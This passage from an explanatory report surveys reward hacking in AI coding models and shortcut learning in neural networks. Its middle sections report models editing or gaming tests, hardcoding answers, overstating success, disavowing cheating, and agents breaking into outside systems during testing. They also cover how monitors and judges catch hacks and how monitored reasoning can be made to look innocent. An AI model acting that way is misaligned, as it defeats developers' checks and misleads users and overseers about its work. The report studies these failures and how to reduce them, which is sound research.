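With no penalty, *c* is 0 and the expected score is simply *p*. Guessing therefore pays whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t*, telling the model what it is, and setting the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected score then becomes

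(*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9.

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The first answers "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. Under right-or-wrong marking, the second model scores 64 and the first scores 60, so a developer who chose by that score would release the second, despite its 36 false statements. With a threshold of 0.75, the second model loses 3 points for each wrong answer and scores −44, while the first still scores 60.

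The same arithmetic applies when reinforcement learning uses right-or-wrong marks as the reward. Suppose a model's guesses at a certain question are right one time in twenty. A correct guess gets a reward of 1, far above the average, while "I don't know" gets 0, which is always below it. Over many rounds, training makes the model guess more often and say "I don't know" less often.

Grading is only part of the explanation. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining also produces errors, because a model cannot infer an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from patterns in language. Penalizing wrong answers would not supply the missing fact, and it helps only if the model has a usable estimate of *p*. Whether models' stated confidence matches their accuracy is a separate, empirical question. A severe penalty also has a drawback, since a model that never answers scores 0 and so beats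 one that answers often but with accuracy below the threshold.

### Tests that stand in for working code

An automatic test of code checks only particular results, such as the output for a given input or the time taken, and a model that can edit files may be able to affect the test itself. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that models had raised their scores by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. The report dealt mainly with OpenAI's o3. Researchers often call this behaviour cheating, though the word need not imply intention.

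METR tried several instructions to prevent it. The results below come from the table reproduced in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026).

| Instruction to the model | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original task only | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

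Cheating still occurred in 70% to 95% of attempts when the prompt asked for honest work. The round percentages suggest that METR made about 20 attempts with each prompt. If so, 10 percentage points is only two attempts, and the differences between the prompts mean little. Chance is a less likely explanation for the high rate under every prompt. When METR asked models about this sort of behaviour, their answers disavowed it.

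Newer models still have this problem. According to Rogero, METR found in early 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode test. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard set of software repairs. According to the audit, in 63% of the successful attempts Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into outside systems while being tested, apparently to do better on the test.

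These figures come from tests that reward a high score, and they may differ in ordinary use. Rogero cites a study in which Transluce, a research organisation, searched transcripts of real coding sessions for models that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce classed nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe cases.

### Reinforcement learning raises the rates

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) provide the most direct evidence about causes. They built eight settings in which a model could reward hack. In one, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, the model had to summarise several texts, but one file was empty and the check covered only the answer's format. In a third, an assistant had to decide whether its user should read an email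 that recommended a different assistant.

The remaining settings were a customer-service agent that could choose which customers to ask for a rating, easy and hard programming problems that each had one wrong test, and two kinds of multiple-choice question in which the prompt revealed that a bad answer would score well. Every leading model tested hacked at least sometimes in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 hacked most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 hacked least often.

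Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, each before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of hacking rose in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. The smallest rise was in a pair whose starting model had already learned from the written reasoning of two other reasoning models, so it was not a clean baseline. In the other three pairs, the rate rose by at least 56%.

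These are all relative increases. The average was 301% in the three coding settings, so rates roughly quadrupled, and 43% in the five other settings, which would take a rate of 10% to about 14%. Reinforcement learning for reasoning relies heavily on mathematics and programming problems, so the larger increase came in tasks closer to the training. Some of that increase may reflect greater ability, because before this training the models often had trouble getting far enough in the empty-file task to hack it. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of habits that earned reward in training from that of a general style of reasoning that happens to lead to hacks.

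Longer reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models tested at both levels hacked more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but in three cases the margins of error overlapped. The two Claude models hacked at least as often without written reasoning as with it, so more reasoning did not consistently lead to more hacking.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a much larger gap between two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training consisted mainly of fine-tuning on examples, exploited weaknesses in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%, about 23 times as often. The two models share their architecture and pretraining but differ in all later training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, using different tasks, found a rise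 of only 56% between V3 and R1, whose training also included fine-tuning. No single figure describes how much reinforcement learning increases hacking.

Thaman also tested harder versions of his tasks, which required more honest work but offered the same opportunities to cheat. An honest solution typically took 23 steps with the model's tools instead of 12. The hacking rate rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is small enough that it could be chance. In tasks made of several linked stages, hacking increased sharply at the fifth stage, the first whose result the model could not check.

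### When training does not produce hacking

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, complicates this account. To watch reward hacking develop during training, the group collected about 750 coding problems whose answer-checking programs had flaws of 26 kinds in total, then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on them. The models learned hacking very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Many of the apparent hacks were faulty attempts to solve the problem that passed because the test was weak.

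One reason may be that reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that a model already produces occasionally. If a hack appears once in 10,000 attempts, a run of 1,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of including it, but a hack that appears once in 20 attempts will earn reward almost from the start.

EleutherAI next fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the 13 other kinds. When told to look for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. The two models were therefore similarly able to find exploits but differed greatly in how often they used them unprompted. This is good evidence against the idea that a flawed reward always leads to hacking, at least in training runs of this size. It does not show that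 Qwen models would still rarely hack in the far longer training runs at large companies.

### Whether abler models hack more

Researchers disagree about whether hacking increases with ability, largely because they count different things.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested whether language models cheat on coding tasks. The researchers took problems from LiveCodeBench (short programming exercises) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and changed the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. Some versions altered one expected result, and others demanded two incompatible results. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, so any pass counted as cheating. On SWE-bench tasks with one altered result, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, compared with 2.9% on the equivalent LiveCodeBench exercises. More capable models generally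 cheated more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Tasks without an honest solution are unusual, and *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* argues that they show how models exploit bad specifications rather than how models handle hard problems. It reports that models also hack on challenging, realistic tasks. Thaman's results support this finding, because all of his tasks had honest solutions.

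In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about ability. They gave models 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a small data reader to an operating-system kernel. The models could see tests of individual features, but not tests that combined those features. For a database, a visible test might check that the program can join two tables, while a hidden one joins them, groups the rows and filters the result. The researchers measured hacking as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

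Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but gaps were larger for weaker models and longer programs. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, though program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Some gaps came from exploits that looked deliberate, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that only stored the answers to the visible tests. Others came from programs whose parts worked separately but not together. An honest programmer who lacked the skill to finish the task would produce the same gap, so SpecBench is a better measure of how far visible tests overstate code quality than of cheating.

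The results of ImpossibleBench and SpecBench conflict less than they appear to. The chance of a successful hack is the chance that a model attempts one multiplied by the chance that the attempt works. A more capable model is more likely to succeed if it tries, but it also solves more tasks honestly and so has fewer occasions to try. ImpossibleBench removes the honest solution, so capability affects the result only by making attempted hacks more likely to work. SpecBench counts unfinished work as hacking, which puts weaker models at a disadvantage.

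Cursor's *Reward Hacking Is Swamping Model Intelligence Gains* (2026) found far more hacking in newer, more sophisticated models than in older ones, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 91.2% to 82.0% under a stricter test procedure. Cursor sells its own coding model, but the results were unflattering to that model too, which had the largest gap between scores under the two procedures on one of the test sets.

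Thaman found that Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, 88.5% and 87.9%, but their hacking rates were 0% and 11.8%. Ability alone cannot explain this difference, and the most likely cause is how the companies trained the models. A low hacking rate on one test also does not guarantee a low rate on another, as METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 on MirrorCode show.

### Learned shortcut or deliberate choice

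Reward hacking can be interpreted as a learned shortcut, a rule that works in training but fails where the intended rule would succeed. During training, "make the check pass" and "do the task" usually lead to the same behaviour. When a check is faulty, the two rules lead to different behaviour, and training rewards the first. On this interpretation, a model can hack its reward without representing what the developer wanted.

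The other interpretation is that the model identifies an exploit and uses it despite having information that the user would object. Models' written reasoning partly supports this. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of the hacks by models that showed their reasoning. The disavowals METR collected also show that the models could give the right judgement about cheating when asked. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained versions of o3 to hold particular beliefs about what people wanted and what the grading program would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and this preference grew as training continued.

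None of this is conclusive. Written reasoning does not always reflect the process that produced an action, and in most of the rationales Thaman quotes, the model describes the exploit as a sensible way to save time. A model's disavowal of cheating in conversation may also have little connection with its behaviour in a coding task. Developers train conversational answers largely on human approval, which favours condemning cheating, but train coding largely on whether tests pass. A model could learn to condemn cheating in conversation and to cheat in coding without ever using one to check the other.

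The two interpretations are compatible if "deliberate" means only that the model's plan refers to the check and how to satisfy it. The before-and-after pairs suggest that training creates the tendency, which a reasoning model can then act on through explicit planning. The behaviour often depends on the prompt, which would be surprising if it were a fixed reflex. The experiments do not establish that a model wants the reward or experiences a conflict about cheating.

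### Changing the instructions and the tests

Several of the studies measured how simple changes affected the rate of hacking, and the table gives the rates before and after each change. The first six rows come from Zhong and colleagues' contradictory tasks, and the last from Thaman's benchmark.

| Change | Model and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
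| Stricter instructions | o3, LiveCodeBench | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for help | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for help | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |
| More secure tests | 13 models, Thaman's tasks | 6.5% | 0.8% |

The strictest instructions were to stop if a test contradicted the specification and explain the fault instead of writing code to get past it. METR mostly just asked for honest work in its prompts, which may be why they achieved so little. In their loosest prompt, Zhong and colleagues told the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests. It couldn't do both, so some of the "cheating" was arguably the model following one of its two instructions.

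Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that naming the unwanted behaviour in the prompt reduced hacking in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. In the sales setting, hacking fell almost to zero. But the researchers knew which exploit to forbid, and a developer usually would not.

An option to stop works much as credit for "I don't know" does, by giving the model an acceptable response when it cannot do the task. In the empty-file setting, letting models skip an impossible item brought the rate below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. The option helped less in the programming settings, and across the settings it helped models from companies other than OpenAI and xAI little or not at all. Zhong and colleagues likewise saw a much smaller effect in Claude Opus 4.1 than in the OpenAI models.

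When Zhong and colleagues let models resubmit after a failed test, the average success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but cheating on the contradictory tasks also rose, from 33% to 38%.

Restricting access to the tests can reduce cheating even if a model ignores instructions not to cheat. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but models did worse on ordinary tasks because they could no longer learn from the tests. Read-only access preserved performance on ordinary tasks and reduced cheating most in models that cheated mainly by editing tests, such as Claude Opus 4.1.

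Thaman combined several measures, including stricter checks on each step, protected scoring files and less access to files the task did not require. Hacking fell by 88%, while the share of tasks completed barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. His original setup followed common practice in public benchmarks, so many existing tests could probably be improved with little effect on task completion. The measures address known exploits, and he expects them to help less as models get better at finding subtle ones. Secure tests matter even more during training than afterwards, because a successful hack during training earns reward, and models that learn to hack can go on to other misconduct.

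Developers can also look for hacking after the fact. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a language model judge was highly effective in clear cases and that hidden tests added little. Hidden tests revealed much more in SpecBench, where the programs were larger and many faults lay in how the parts worked together. Zhong and colleagues' judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on short LiveCodeBench exercises but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where there was more code to examine.

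Reading a model's reasoning can expose hacks that are hard to see in the code, but it would have missed the 28% of Thaman's cases that had no stated rationale. Rogero warns against making this kind of monitoring part of the reward, because a model can then learn to produce reasoning that looks innocent while it continues to hack.

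## Shortcut learning and reliance on the wrong features

A network can fail even when its labels are correct and its loss measures error fairly. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network could also get its training answers right by recognising which hospital a scan came from. Geirhos and colleagues call any rule like this a "shortcut", meaning that it passes standard tests but fails where the intended rule would still work.

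### Rules that pass the test

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by how far each one holds up. Their star-and-moon pictures give an example of every kind.

| Rule | Training pictures | In-distribution test | Shapes in new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Memorise each training picture | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Go by position | Works | Works | Fails |
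| Go by shape | Works | Works | Works |

Which of the last two rules is the shortcut depends on what the designer wants. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same point about bird photographs. Someone sorting them by species should ignore the scenery, but when sorting them by habitat, the scenery is the core feature (the property the task is about).

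Researchers also call a model that relies on shortcuts a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was usually right only when he could see someone who knew the answer. People unknowingly tensed slightly as the taps approached the correct number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and Hans stopped at that signal. Von Osten had not cheated, but people had wrongly assumed that Hans's correct answers came from arithmetic.

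Geirhos and colleagues tell a similar story about rats that appeared to find their way through a maze using subtle differences in colour, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

### Birds on the wrong background

A standard example is a network that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Suppose 95% of the photographs show the bird on its matching background, water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. The table compares a rule that uses only the background with one that uses only the bird's shape and is assumed to classify 90% of birds correctly.

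| Group | Photographs per 1,000 | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Landbird on land | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Waterbird on land | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Landbird on water | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| All photographs | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |

The background rule scores five percentage points higher than the shape rule on an in-distribution test, so a developer who chose by that score would pick it. But it is always wrong on mismatched photographs, so it would score only 50%, no better than guessing, if the four groups were the same size. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a model does worst, which is 0% for the background rule and 90% for the shape rule.

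In this example the background predicts the label better than the core feature does, so we would expect training to find it. It is harder to explain why a network sometimes relies on a feature that predicts the label only as well as the core feature, or less well.

### Predictivity and availability

Predictivity is how often a feature agrees with the label. The background agrees with it 95% of the time. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input. A lake that fills most of the picture is more available than the shape of a beak.

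In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial datasets to vary these two properties separately. Each example began as two hidden numbers. The sign of one, the core feature, matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the other, the shortcut, usually matched it less often. The researchers then mixed both into a list of 100 numbers, which was the network's only input. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger factor before mixing.

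The two hidden numbers were correlated, so even the best possible classifier might use the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that classifier's. Networks relied more on the more available feature when both were equally predictive, and they relied on a shortcut that was available enough even when it was less predictive. With a shortcut that was 85% predictive and 64 times as strong as the core feature, adding layers increased the bias.

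The same thing happened with pictures that each contained a square whose colour carried the core feature and a circle whose colour carried the shortcut. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too heavily on the circle when it was larger, even if its colour was less predictive. This may be why networks often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

Gradient descent partly explains this effect. In a model with one weight per feature, the slope of the loss for a weight is proportional to the size of its feature. If one feature is ten times as large as another, its weight changes ten times as fast, and each change in that weight moves the output ten times as far. The larger feature's influence on the output therefore grows 100 times as fast at the start. Once the larger feature gives the right answer on most examples, the loss on those examples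 is small, and they contribute little to the slope for any other weight. This leaves the model with few useful examples for learning the smaller feature, an effect researchers call gradient starvation.

### Simplicity bias

Some features also require more complicated rules to use than others. Trained networks tend to settle on simple rules when several fit the data, a tendency called simplicity bias. Researchers long regarded this bias as a strength, because a simple rule is less likely than a complicated one to fit the training data by accident, but *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed how much harm it can do.

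Their best-known experiment used images whose upper half was a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection and whose lower half was a photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to give the label. The researchers trained four well-known image networks on 50,000 of these images, and all four reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the photographs so that they no longer matched the labels, accuracy didn't change and the confidence scores were essentially the same. When they shuffled the digits instead, the networks' scores no longer distinguished the classes. Yet one of the four networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy at telling cars from trucks when it was trained on the photographs alone.

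Shah and colleagues also used features that are single numbers, and measured each feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces, or cuts, needed in the boundary between the classes. One cut is enough if positive numbers mean one class and negative numbers the other, while six are needed if the classes alternate in seven bands along the number line. In one dataset, the one-cut feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of many seven-band features could give 100%. Networks trained on all the features scored about 95% and depended entirely on the one-cut feature. Networks of the same sizes scored 100% after the researchers removed that feature, so they were capable of learning the more accurate rule. In this case, simplicity bias lowered accuracy even on the in-distribution test.

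Two ordinary remedies failed on these datasets. An ensemble of separately trained networks still used none of the complicated features, because each network had learned the same simple one. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered examples to the training data, did not help either.

It is less clear how far these results apply to natural data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that experiments of this kind use partly artificial datasets because nobody has a general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and a proof for networks with one hidden layer, which are much smaller than those in use. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the joined images and reports that a method based on the leading components of a network's weights can find networks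 that use the photographs. If so, networks ignore the lower half entirely because of how people normally train them, not because they cannot learn to use it.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) provides stronger support, using images in which texture matters most. It separated coarse patterns, which change slowly across an image, from fine ones. Together, the fine patterns were better predictors, but the networks learned from a few coarse ones instead, and did so again when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points. The networks learned from the fine patterns only when the coarse ones were absent from the training images.

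### How the usual loss favours a shortcut

Suppose the core feature is perfectly predictive and as simple as the shortcut. A bird's body always determines whether it is a waterbird, so a network could reduce its loss almost to zero without using the background. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, explain why it may use the background anyway.

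If the two labels are +1 and −1, the margin of an example is the model's output multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive when the model is right and larger when the model is more confident. The usual loss, −ln *p*, falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Gradient descent therefore keeps enlarging the weights even after the model classifies every training example correctly. For a linear model, the direction of the weights approaches that of the max-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squares among all weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

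A preference for small weights favors features with large values. Suppose the core feature is always +1 or −1, matching the label, and the shortcut is +10 or −10. To reach a margin of 1, a model using only the core feature needs a weight of 1, whose square is 1. A model using only the shortcut needs a weight of 0.1, whose square is 0.01.

The shortcut gives the wrong answer on mismatched examples, but a model can memorise those. Suppose there is one such example among 100, and each example also contains 300 numbers of pure noise. The shortcut gives the mismatched example a margin of −1, which has to rise by 2. Small weights that follow the pattern of that example's noise can do this, adding about 4/300, or 0.013, to the sum of squared weights. This disturbs the other margins slightly, and correcting for that brings the total to about 0.04. The shortcut and memorised noise together still need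 a far smaller sum of squared weights than the core feature, which needs 1. Every further mismatched example increases the sum, so the shortcut has this advantage only while mismatches are rare.

Puli and colleagues proved a general version of this result for linear models and tested it on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. The shortcut was ten times as large as the core feature and agreed with the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. The model classified every training example correctly but scored below 40% on the test examples, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. It got about 90% of test examples right when the shortcut pointed to the correct label and about 30% when it did not. A model that relied on the core feature would have scored 100% on both groups.

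Hermann and colleagues found hardly any shortcut bias in linear models, which seems to contradict this, but the difference probably comes from their data. Neither of their features was perfectly predictive, and their inputs contained no extra noise that a model could use to memorise exceptions, so no linear model could fit every example. The loss is then lowest at finite weights, and training does not move towards the max-margin solution.

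### Whether more examples help

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as compression. The best rule minimizes the total number of bits needed to write down the rule and to record the labels given its predictions.

In the bird example, suppose, with invented figures, that the background rule takes 100 bits to describe and the shape rule takes 1,000, and that this time the shape rule is always right. The background rule is wrong on 5% of photographs, so recording the labels with it takes about 0.29 bits per photograph. For 1,000 photographs, the background rule needs about 386 bits in total, compared with 1,000 for the shape rule, and is the better choice. The shape rule becomes better above about 3,100 photographs. If the background matched 99% of the time, that threshold would be about 11,000. If it always matched, the background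 rule would be better for any number of photographs.

On a partly artificial benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor. Their theory also predicts that extra data will sometimes do harm, because enough examples make it worthwhile to learn a complicated cue specific to the training environment.

Training may not find the rule that the theory predicts is best for a given amount of data. The outcome depends largely on how the network responds to the mismatched examples. For the loss −ln *p*, an example pushes on the network's output with a strength of 1 − *p*. Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on each of 95 matched photographs and 0.01 on each of five mismatched ones. The matched photographs exert a total push of 0.95, and the mismatched ones exert 4.95. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues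 that once a network has fully learned the shortcut, the mismatched examples dominate training, and that in sufficiently capable models this can overcome simplicity bias and lead the network to learn the core feature.

Puli and colleagues' linear model also had training examples that the shortcut got wrong, but it memorised these exceptions instead of learning the core feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) also gives a less hopeful result, in a mathematical analysis of a two-layer network. The true label depends on whether two inputs differ, while a simpler feature usually agrees with the label. As training continues, the simple feature eventually suppresses the true rule. These results can all be right, since they concern different networks and data. A network may respond to the exceptions by learning the core feature or by memorising them,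 depending on which is easier for it.

### Transformers and simpler networks

The kind of network matters too. Language models are Transformers, networks in which every position in a text can draw on information from earlier positions. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) used more than 50,000 training runs to compare small Transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the plain layered networks described at the beginning of this report.

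Each feature in this study was the parity of a hidden selection of bits in a string of zeros and ones. The parity is 1 if the number of ones among the selected bits is odd. Changing any selected bit flips the parity, so knowing only some of those bits doesn't help predict it, and longer strings make the feature harder to find. Paren could therefore set a feature's availability through the length of its string, and its predictivity by giving a fixed share of examples the wrong label.

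Transformers handled wrong labels better than MLPs, which often memorised them. MLPs did better on long strings and improved steadily with more data. In one test, five weak features each agreed with the label 60% of the time and a sixth always did. If the weak features err independently, a majority vote of the five is right about 68% of the time, so a network could be much more accurate by using the sixth. With 8,000 training examples, both kinds of network fitted about 99.9% of the training set, mostly by memorising the answers, but they struggled to use the perfect feature once its string reached ten bits, or 14 when the weak features were only two bits long. With unlimited fresh examples, which make memorising impossible, the MLPs improved but the Transformers often got worse.

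Paren concludes that a strong simplicity bias helps Transformers ignore noise but also keeps them from using complicated features. The comparison is confounded because, at a given width setting, the Transformers had about 35 times as many weights, and the two kinds of network also differed in learning rate and in measures against overfitting. When only two features were present and the training set had at least 80,000 examples, both kinds used the better feature.

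Noise in the input may affect Transformers differently from noise in the labels. According to *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), Transformers are biased towards functions whose output rarely changes when one input bit flips. When the input bits are noisy, this bias can keep a Transformer from learning functions that a model without it could in principle learn.

### Hospitals, image tags and unlabelled data

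Zech and colleagues' study is still one of the clearest real cases because the researchers tested the cause. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would give 1. The network trained on scans from two hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from those systems and 0.815 on scans from a third. About 34% of scans showed pneumonia in one of the two training systems and about 1% in the other, so ranking scans by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Separate networks identified the hospital system correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

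The researchers then chose subsets of the scans to control the rate of pneumonia at each site. When the rates at the two training hospitals were equal, the network performed about as well at the third. When the rates differed tenfold, it did better on the in-distribution test but worse at the third hospital, so ordinary testing would have shown only the improvement.

The COVID-19 pandemic produced a similar problem on a larger scale. Researchers hurriedly assembled training sets that took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such data. The networks were highly accurate on held-back images from the same collections but much less accurate on images from other hospitals. Maps of the pixels that influenced the networks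 highlighted text markers and the edges of the image as well as the lungs.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations like these, which arise from how people collect the data, from correlations that exist in the world. More careful collection would have prevented the COVID-19 problem, but waterbirds spend more time near water, so even a random sample of bird photographs would contain that shortcut.

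*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) examined an image classifier that was good at recognising horses. About a fifth of the horse photographs in its dataset happened to carry the same photographer's source tag in a lower corner, and the classifier was relying on it. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the picture as a horse. The classifier was an older type of model, not a deep network, so shortcuts are not limited to neural networks.

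These models all learned from labels, but models trained without labels can also learn shortcuts. *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (Kauffmann et al., 2025) examined networks that learn general-purpose descriptions of images, and others that learn what normal items look like in order to flag unusual ones. In medical and industrial examples, both could give accurate results for the wrong reasons, and performance dropped when conditions changed in plausible ways. Developers build many systems on top of one such network, and each system can inherit its shortcuts.

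### Shortcuts in language

Early evidence of shortcut learning in language came from natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Because the answer depends on how the sentences relate, a model that sees only the hypothesis should be right about a third of the time. Gururangan and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained such a model, and it was right about 67% of the time on one large dataset and 53% on another. The paid workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues, known as annotation artefacts. For instance, they often contradicted a premise by adding a word such as "nobody" or "never". Training a model on only half the input is an easy way to look for such artefacts.

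A year later McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS for shortcuts that use both sentences. One such shortcut is assuming that a hypothesis follows whenever all its words appear in the premise. This works for most pairs in the usual datasets, but it fails when the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, then a leading language model, did well on ordinary test sentences but was wrong on most HANS pairs in which the hypothesis did not follow. It relied on three syntactic heuristics, based on shared words, shared sequences of words and shared grammatical units.

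Researchers can still induce shortcuts in today's language models, which are far more capable than BERT. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a model links a subject with the sentence patterns in which that subject usually appears. A sentence pattern here is the order of the parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" have the same pattern, and in the paper's illustration a model answers "France" to both.

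To test this in a controlled setting, the researchers fine-tuned the open OLMo-2 models on 21,606 statements linking pairs such as a city and its country. Each subject area had its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models on the same pairs, using either the subject's own pattern or one from another subject. The table shows the 13-billion-parameter model's share of correct answers.

| Change to the wording | Usual pattern | Borrowed pattern |
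|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Key words replaced by opposites | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words of the same kind | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Same meaning, different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Accuracy fell by more than half when a sentence used another subject's pattern, though the facts were the same. When the sentence kept its usual pattern, replacing key words with their opposites barely affected accuracy, even though it changed the meaning. The model had not simply memorised that the two names belong together, because it would then have done equally well with another subject's pattern. Meaning still had some effect, since accuracy collapsed when random words made the sentence nonsensical. Larger models depended on the pattern at least as much as small ones.

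Shaib and colleagues also report weaker evidence of drops in models as released. On a task of judging the sentiment of short messages, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.69 to 0.36 when the wording used synonyms in an unfamiliar pattern. The researchers call this result speculative because they do not know whether GPT-4o trained on the dataset. They also classed patterns as familiar or unfamiliar by whether the model had answered correctly with them, which would produce some gap even if sentence patterns had no effect. The study did not include reasoning models.

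A small experiment from July 2026 shows how much a trivial cue can affect a model. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned two language models with about a billion parameters each to tell positive from negative film reviews, and made capitalisation agree with the label in some of the training data. When capitalisation was not linked to the label in training, Llama 3.2 scored 93.2% on reviews without the cue and Gemma 3 scored 91.8%. When the two agreed 99% of the time, scores on reviews without the cue fell to 49.0% for Llama and 60.2% for Gemma. Llama was at chance even though it was able to learn the task and had the full text of every review.

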